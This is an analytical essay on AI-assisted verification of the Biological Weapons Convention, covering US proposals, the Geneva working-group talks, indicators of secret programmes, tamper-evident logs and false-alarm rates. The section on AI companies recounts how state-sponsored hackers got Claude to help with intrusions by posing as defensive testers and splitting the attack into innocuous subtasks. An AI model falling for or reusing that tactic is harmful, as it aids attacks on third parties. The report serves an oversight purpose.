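Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid pandemic, accused many countries of continuing risky research, and hoped the UN could play a constructive role. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, compares the video with the transcript and finds that Trump read the announcement from a prepared text, so the rest of the administration had presumably agreed to it. However, the White House published no plan, and the public heard nothing more for over two months.

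On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva during the annual meeting of BWC members. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three discussion questions.

DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly returns, flag research that might be a problem, watch supply chains, detect an attack early, trace the attacker and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than Trump's. When he turned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

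Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Energy then described other uses of AI, such as drug development and disease monitoring. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, ensure it worked and maintain trust in it. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the questions. The United States submitted no working paper on the plan.

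Most of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, but few would expose a state that was using AI to design a weapon. Flagging suspicious research comes closest, but it works only if the state leaves some trace of the research where others can see it.

The administration may also lack the staff to develop the idea. *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post article, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term, but by August 2026 relied on a handful of people, including a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

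Other governments said little about the proposal in public. After a US briefing for several delegations in December, one participant described the initiative as enough to keep people busy for a couple of years but lacking substance. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on BWC meetings, acknowledges that many aspects were unresolved but takes DiNanno's presence as a sign of political attention.

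Outside experts were more welcoming. NTI called the proposal timely and was already planning a pilot project to test how well AI could detect signs of weapons work. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised BWC members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. This advice is reasonable, since the United States had long resisted verification.

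### Thirty years of trying

In 1991 BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. By September 1993 the experts had assessed 21 measures, including surveillance of publications, satellite images, interviews with staff and sampling inside laboratories. They concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could help.

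Negotiators then worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiators needed consensus, so the rejection ended the talks.

Later US governments looked for smaller steps. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged delegations to "break out of old all-or-nothing mindsets" in the *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021). A year later, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told BWC members that verification had been deadlocked for 20 years, according to Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022). She wanted them to use "the tools of modern science" to develop a protocol governments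 could accept.

AI could meet part of the US objection of 2001, because a system that reads public information doesn't require outsiders to enter defence laboratories or drug factories. But it doesn't answer the complaint that verification would miss cheats, because a government hiding a programme has more control over what it publishes than over what an inspector might find.

### The talks in Geneva

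The BWC's Working Group, which members set up in 2022, has to report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Its draft report recommends a new group on compliance and verification, open to all members. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), there was clear consensus at the February 2026 session that the review conference should create this group, but delegates disagreed about what it should examine.

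The United States wanted verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy existing ones or divert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include peaceful cooperation, and others pointed out that the convention has prohibitions in other articles too. Article III, for example, bans helping anyone else make or acquire the weapons. If verification ignored it, a state that passed AI-designed toxins to an ally might escape attention.

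At the ninth session, in August, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses as evidence of new security challenges. On the second day he announced that delegates had agreed on 90.6% of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement is provisional and no state has to keep to it if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions.

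The United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, although the State Department had supported American work on them. These positions suggest that the US government's new interest in verification may not extend to a binding agreement, though they don't contradict Trump's proposal.

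The session closed on 21 August with only a brief procedural report, and a revised draft followed on 27 August (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Five negotiating days remained. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes progress on the planned scientific advisory body but deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology.

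Members have scheduled the tenth and final session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if the session succeeds, the review conference must still create the verification group, which must then agree on measures. The following review conference is not due until 2032. Any formal system for checking compliance with the BWC, with or without AI, is therefore probably years away.

### Signs of a secret programme

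Governments and researchers can look for signs of weapons work without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. Many of these signs are on VEREX's old list, and AI mainly lets people examine them faster. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a one-year voluntary pilot in which an AI system would compare countries' yearly BWC reports with public data, such as budgets, patents and scientific papers. Human analysts would review anything the system flagged.

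Scientific publications can show what a laboratory is able to do, and sometimes a sudden stop in publishing is more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. An AI system could look for similar gaps across thousands of laboratories. But laboratories also stop publishing when a grant ends or a senior scientist leaves, and biosecurity experts now encourage researchers to withhold some sensitive results. A government could also avoid a gap by having its weapons scientists keep publishing harmless work.

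A sharp change in equipment purchases might show that a laboratory is preparing to grow dangerous organisms or produce them in quantity. Many countries require licences to export such equipment, and *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that AI tools already support export controls. But vaccine makers buy much of the same equipment, so a secret programme can use civilian production as cover, as the Soviet one did. A state with its own manufacturers can also avoid importing any equipment.

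DNA orders come slightly earlier, just before a design is physically made. The Georgetown article suggests that AI models such as Evo 2 could judge what an unfamiliar sequence does, but Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found that such software was not ready for suppliers to use. Better software would still not catch a state that makes its own DNA or orders it through a respectable biodefence institute.

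Changes in staffing could also attract attention, such as a defence ministry hiring many toxin specialists or several well-known scientists no longer attending conferences. A small team using AI design tools would be much less conspicuous than the Soviet programme's huge workforce, and its members could keep their university posts. A ministry could also truthfully say it was hiring for biodefence, then move people to other work later.

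Satellites are good at finding new laboratories, fences and power lines, but they can't show what the buildings are for. Sergiev Posad-6 in Russia is an example. A state could also avoid construction by using an existing medical laboratory. A design team needs only offices and computers, so satellite images wouldn't reveal its work.

Environmental samples can provide much stronger evidence. If investigators found an engineered pathogen in a laboratory drain, the laboratory's owner would have to explain it. AI may also help them tell an engineered outbreak from a natural one. However, the BWC gives nobody the right to take samples on another state's territory, and laboratories can be cleaned before investigators arrive. A sample might also contain only a strain kept for legitimate defensive work. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government disputed the evidence for over a decade.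 New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* says that Russia has continued to stonewall American questions for years.

Computing use would be the most direct sign of AI work, but biological models use too little to stand out. Training the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If an advanced AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips could train it in roughly 58 days. A national laboratory could do this alongside its climate simulations. Running a finished model takes far less computing. Electricity use would not show whether the computers were designing a toxin or an antibiotic.

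Insiders have the best chance of explaining the purpose of this activity. A small AI team would have fewer potential defectors than the Soviet programme, but a defector could bring design files and computer logs, and investigators would learn more from these than from a scientist's memory. They would have to check that the files were genuine, since a false defector helped mislead the United States about Iraq.

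Foreign intelligence agencies might also intercept messages or break into the laboratory's network, which could reveal design work long before any physical evidence existed. But an agency may lose its source by publishing the evidence, and without that evidence other governments would have to take the agency's word.

### Records that show whether anyone changed them

A government that wanted to prove its innocence could keep logs of what its laboratories asked their AI models to do, but it could edit the logs before sharing them. Smith and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, though for laboratory records and BWC returns rather than AI logs. A computer can calculate a hash of a file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash is stored with a date in a place the file's owner can't change, others can later check whether the file has been altered since that date.

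The method would also work for model logs. Each day, a defence laboratory could send hashes of its logs to an outside body while keeping the logs themselves secret. If another state later accused the laboratory of designing a weapon, cleared experts could read the logs and check them against the hashes to see whether anyone had rewritten them after the accusation.

They wouldn't know whether the records were complete. The laboratory could run a second model on an undeclared computer and send hashes only from the first. Smith and colleagues note that the technology in general cannot resolve disputes over completeness or interpretation. Still, a state would have to start falsifying its records on the day the work began, which is harder than altering them later.

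### What AI companies can see

A ministry that uses a foreign company's model leaves records outside its control. The company may be able to see the questions, the answers and the pattern of use over weeks. Its safety staff can close the account and report what they found. Companies have already caught people working for governments this way, although the cases below involved hacking and propaganda, not biology.

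In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers had posed as employees of a security firm running defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and informed the victims and the authorities.

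This shows that a company can sometimes recognise a state operation despite a defensive cover story. But hacking is easier to recognise than weapons design, because evidence on the victims' systems can confirm what happened. A weapons office could pose as a biodefence laboratory and ask much the same questions as a real one. The company would have no break-in to investigate and might never learn whether the designs had a hostile purpose.

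An OpenAI report of February 2026 describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI learned this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT.

A secret biological programme might make mistakes of this kind. Its leaders would be foolish to design weapons on a foreign company's servers, but an official might still paste a memo into a chatbot to improve the wording. Company records are therefore more likely to reveal careless use of AI for supporting tasks than the design work itself.

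Other governments would also have to trust the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and these two reports concerned China, so Beijing could dismiss them as politically convenient. The companies also work closely with their own government. UNN reports that OpenAI recently briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. If an American company discovered that an American agency was breaking a pledge, secrecy rules or fear of losing contracts might keep it from reporting the breach. When an agency runs a company's model on its own classified network, the company may see very little of how the model is used.

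A state that runs an open-weight or home-built model in a closed facility leaves no records with any company. Nobody outside the facility can cut off its access, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know that the state has a copy. Outsiders would have to rely on chip purchases, staff changes, intelligence or a defector, and only the last two are likely to show what the model designed.

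The states most worth watching can run AI in closed facilities. The United States, China and Russia all have the specialists and computers to run their own models, and smaller states can download capable ones. So the evidence from AI companies is strongest against governments that are poor, hurried or careless. A clean record with every major AI company is not evidence that a well-equipped state is keeping its pledge.

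### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI monitor watches 10,000 biological sites worldwide, ten of which are secretly doing weapons work. It detects 90% of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate how well a monitor would perform.

| | Illicit sites | Legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 100 |
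| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,890 |

The monitor raises about 109 alarms, and only nine are real, so a site it flags has about a one in twelve chance of being illicit. Legitimate sites are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 1,100 legitimate sites.

If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would keep about eight of the nine real sites and only one of the false alarms. But the errors probably would be related. A legitimate biodefence laboratory may buy unusual equipment, publish little and have a high fence, all for the same innocent reason, so the three signs together could be little more evidence than one alone.

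Nobody knows how accurate a real monitor would be. To measure how well it finds illicit sites, developers would need many confirmed examples. The best-documented programmes date mostly from before the internet, and none of them involved AI design tools. A system trained on the Soviet case might look for huge factories and miss a small laboratory with a few computers. Smith and colleagues also expect serious problems with reliability and with finding evidence good enough to support an accusation.

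Georgetown Security Studies Review also warns that the system may raise too many false alarms about open, wealthy countries because they publish so much, while overlooking places with little data. Of the 113 governments that filed BWC returns in the latest count, 74 restricted access to them, so a monitor limited to public returns would have only 39 to use. A dishonest state could exploit the system by publishing less or by planting false information about a rival.

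The monitor could still help inspectors. If they had the right to visit all 109 flagged sites, they might find nine of the ten illicit ones without visiting the other 9,891. But the BWC has no inspectorate, so its members would receive a list of suspects with no agreed way to clear them. Russia kept up its accusations over laboratories in Ukraine on a much weaker basis than such a list.

The Georgetown article suggests treating each alarm as a reason to ask a question. The state would receive the reasoning behind the alarm and have time to reply in writing, and formal consultations would follow only if doubts remained. This is a good rule, provided the alarms stay confidential until the state has answered. Otherwise, newspapers would report the alarms, and about eleven in twelve of those reports would cast suspicion on an innocent laboratory.

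Members would also have to agree on who runs the system. Many would object to a monitor controlled by the United States or a single company, even though Trump says everyone can trust it. An international body could run it, but the BWC's support unit has only four staff and would need money, computers and a mandate. Members could reduce suspicion by letting several countries test the same system on the same data.

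### Which promises outsiders could check

The table covers each promise in pledges B and C separately, for a case where outsiders have public data, satellite images and whatever AI companies report, but no right to inspect.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| B: no AI in research or design | Hardly at all in a closed facility; occasionally through a company or defector | A file leaves no physical trace |
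| B: no AI in production or testing | They might find the physical work, but probably not the AI | The same factory can work without AI |
| B: a minister answers to parliament | Yes, where parliament meets in public | The minister may not know the truth |
| C: a yearly list of defensive projects | They can see whether the list appears, and find some omissions | Secret projects leave little to compare |
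| C: no designs more dangerous than known agents | Hardly at all unless somebody makes the agent | Nobody may know how dangerous a design is |

AI could help most with pledge C's list. A program could compare the list with budgets, contracts, patents and papers, and flag for follow-up any projects that appear in one source but not another. This resembles the modest work on yearly returns that DiNanno proposed. The comparison would catch accidental omissions more often than deliberate ones, but correcting the accidental ones would make the remaining gaps easier to notice.

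AI help with the paperwork could also make it more informative when a state files no return. According to Smith and colleagues, 53 BWC members filed no return between 2020 and mid-2025, and 35 had never filed one. Analysts generally blame a shortage of staff and money more than political resistance, so a missing return is currently weak evidence of a government's intentions. If an AI tool let every government prepare a return in a day, a state that still refused could less easily blame a lack of capacity.

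Inspectors with access to a site would be much more likely to find a weapons programme once physical work had begun than when it existed only as a design on a computer. Physical work may involve equipment, waste, injuries or an outbreak, and inspectors could examine equipment, interview staff and take samples.

A drafter could connect the two stages by requiring the laboratory to record each design it decides to produce. Visitors could then compare DNA orders and samples with the record, and ask why the laboratory had made anything unrecorded. The record would need a dated hash, so that nobody could add an innocent explanation afterwards. It would still not cover designs that the laboratory kept for later.

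Physical evidence would also be better at proving a breach of the convention than a breach of pledge B. An illegal stock of anthrax breaches the convention whether or not scientists used AI to develop it. To prove a breach of pledge B, investigators would need the computer records or a witness. A government caught with the anthrax could still deny that it had used AI, though few other governments would care by then whether it had.
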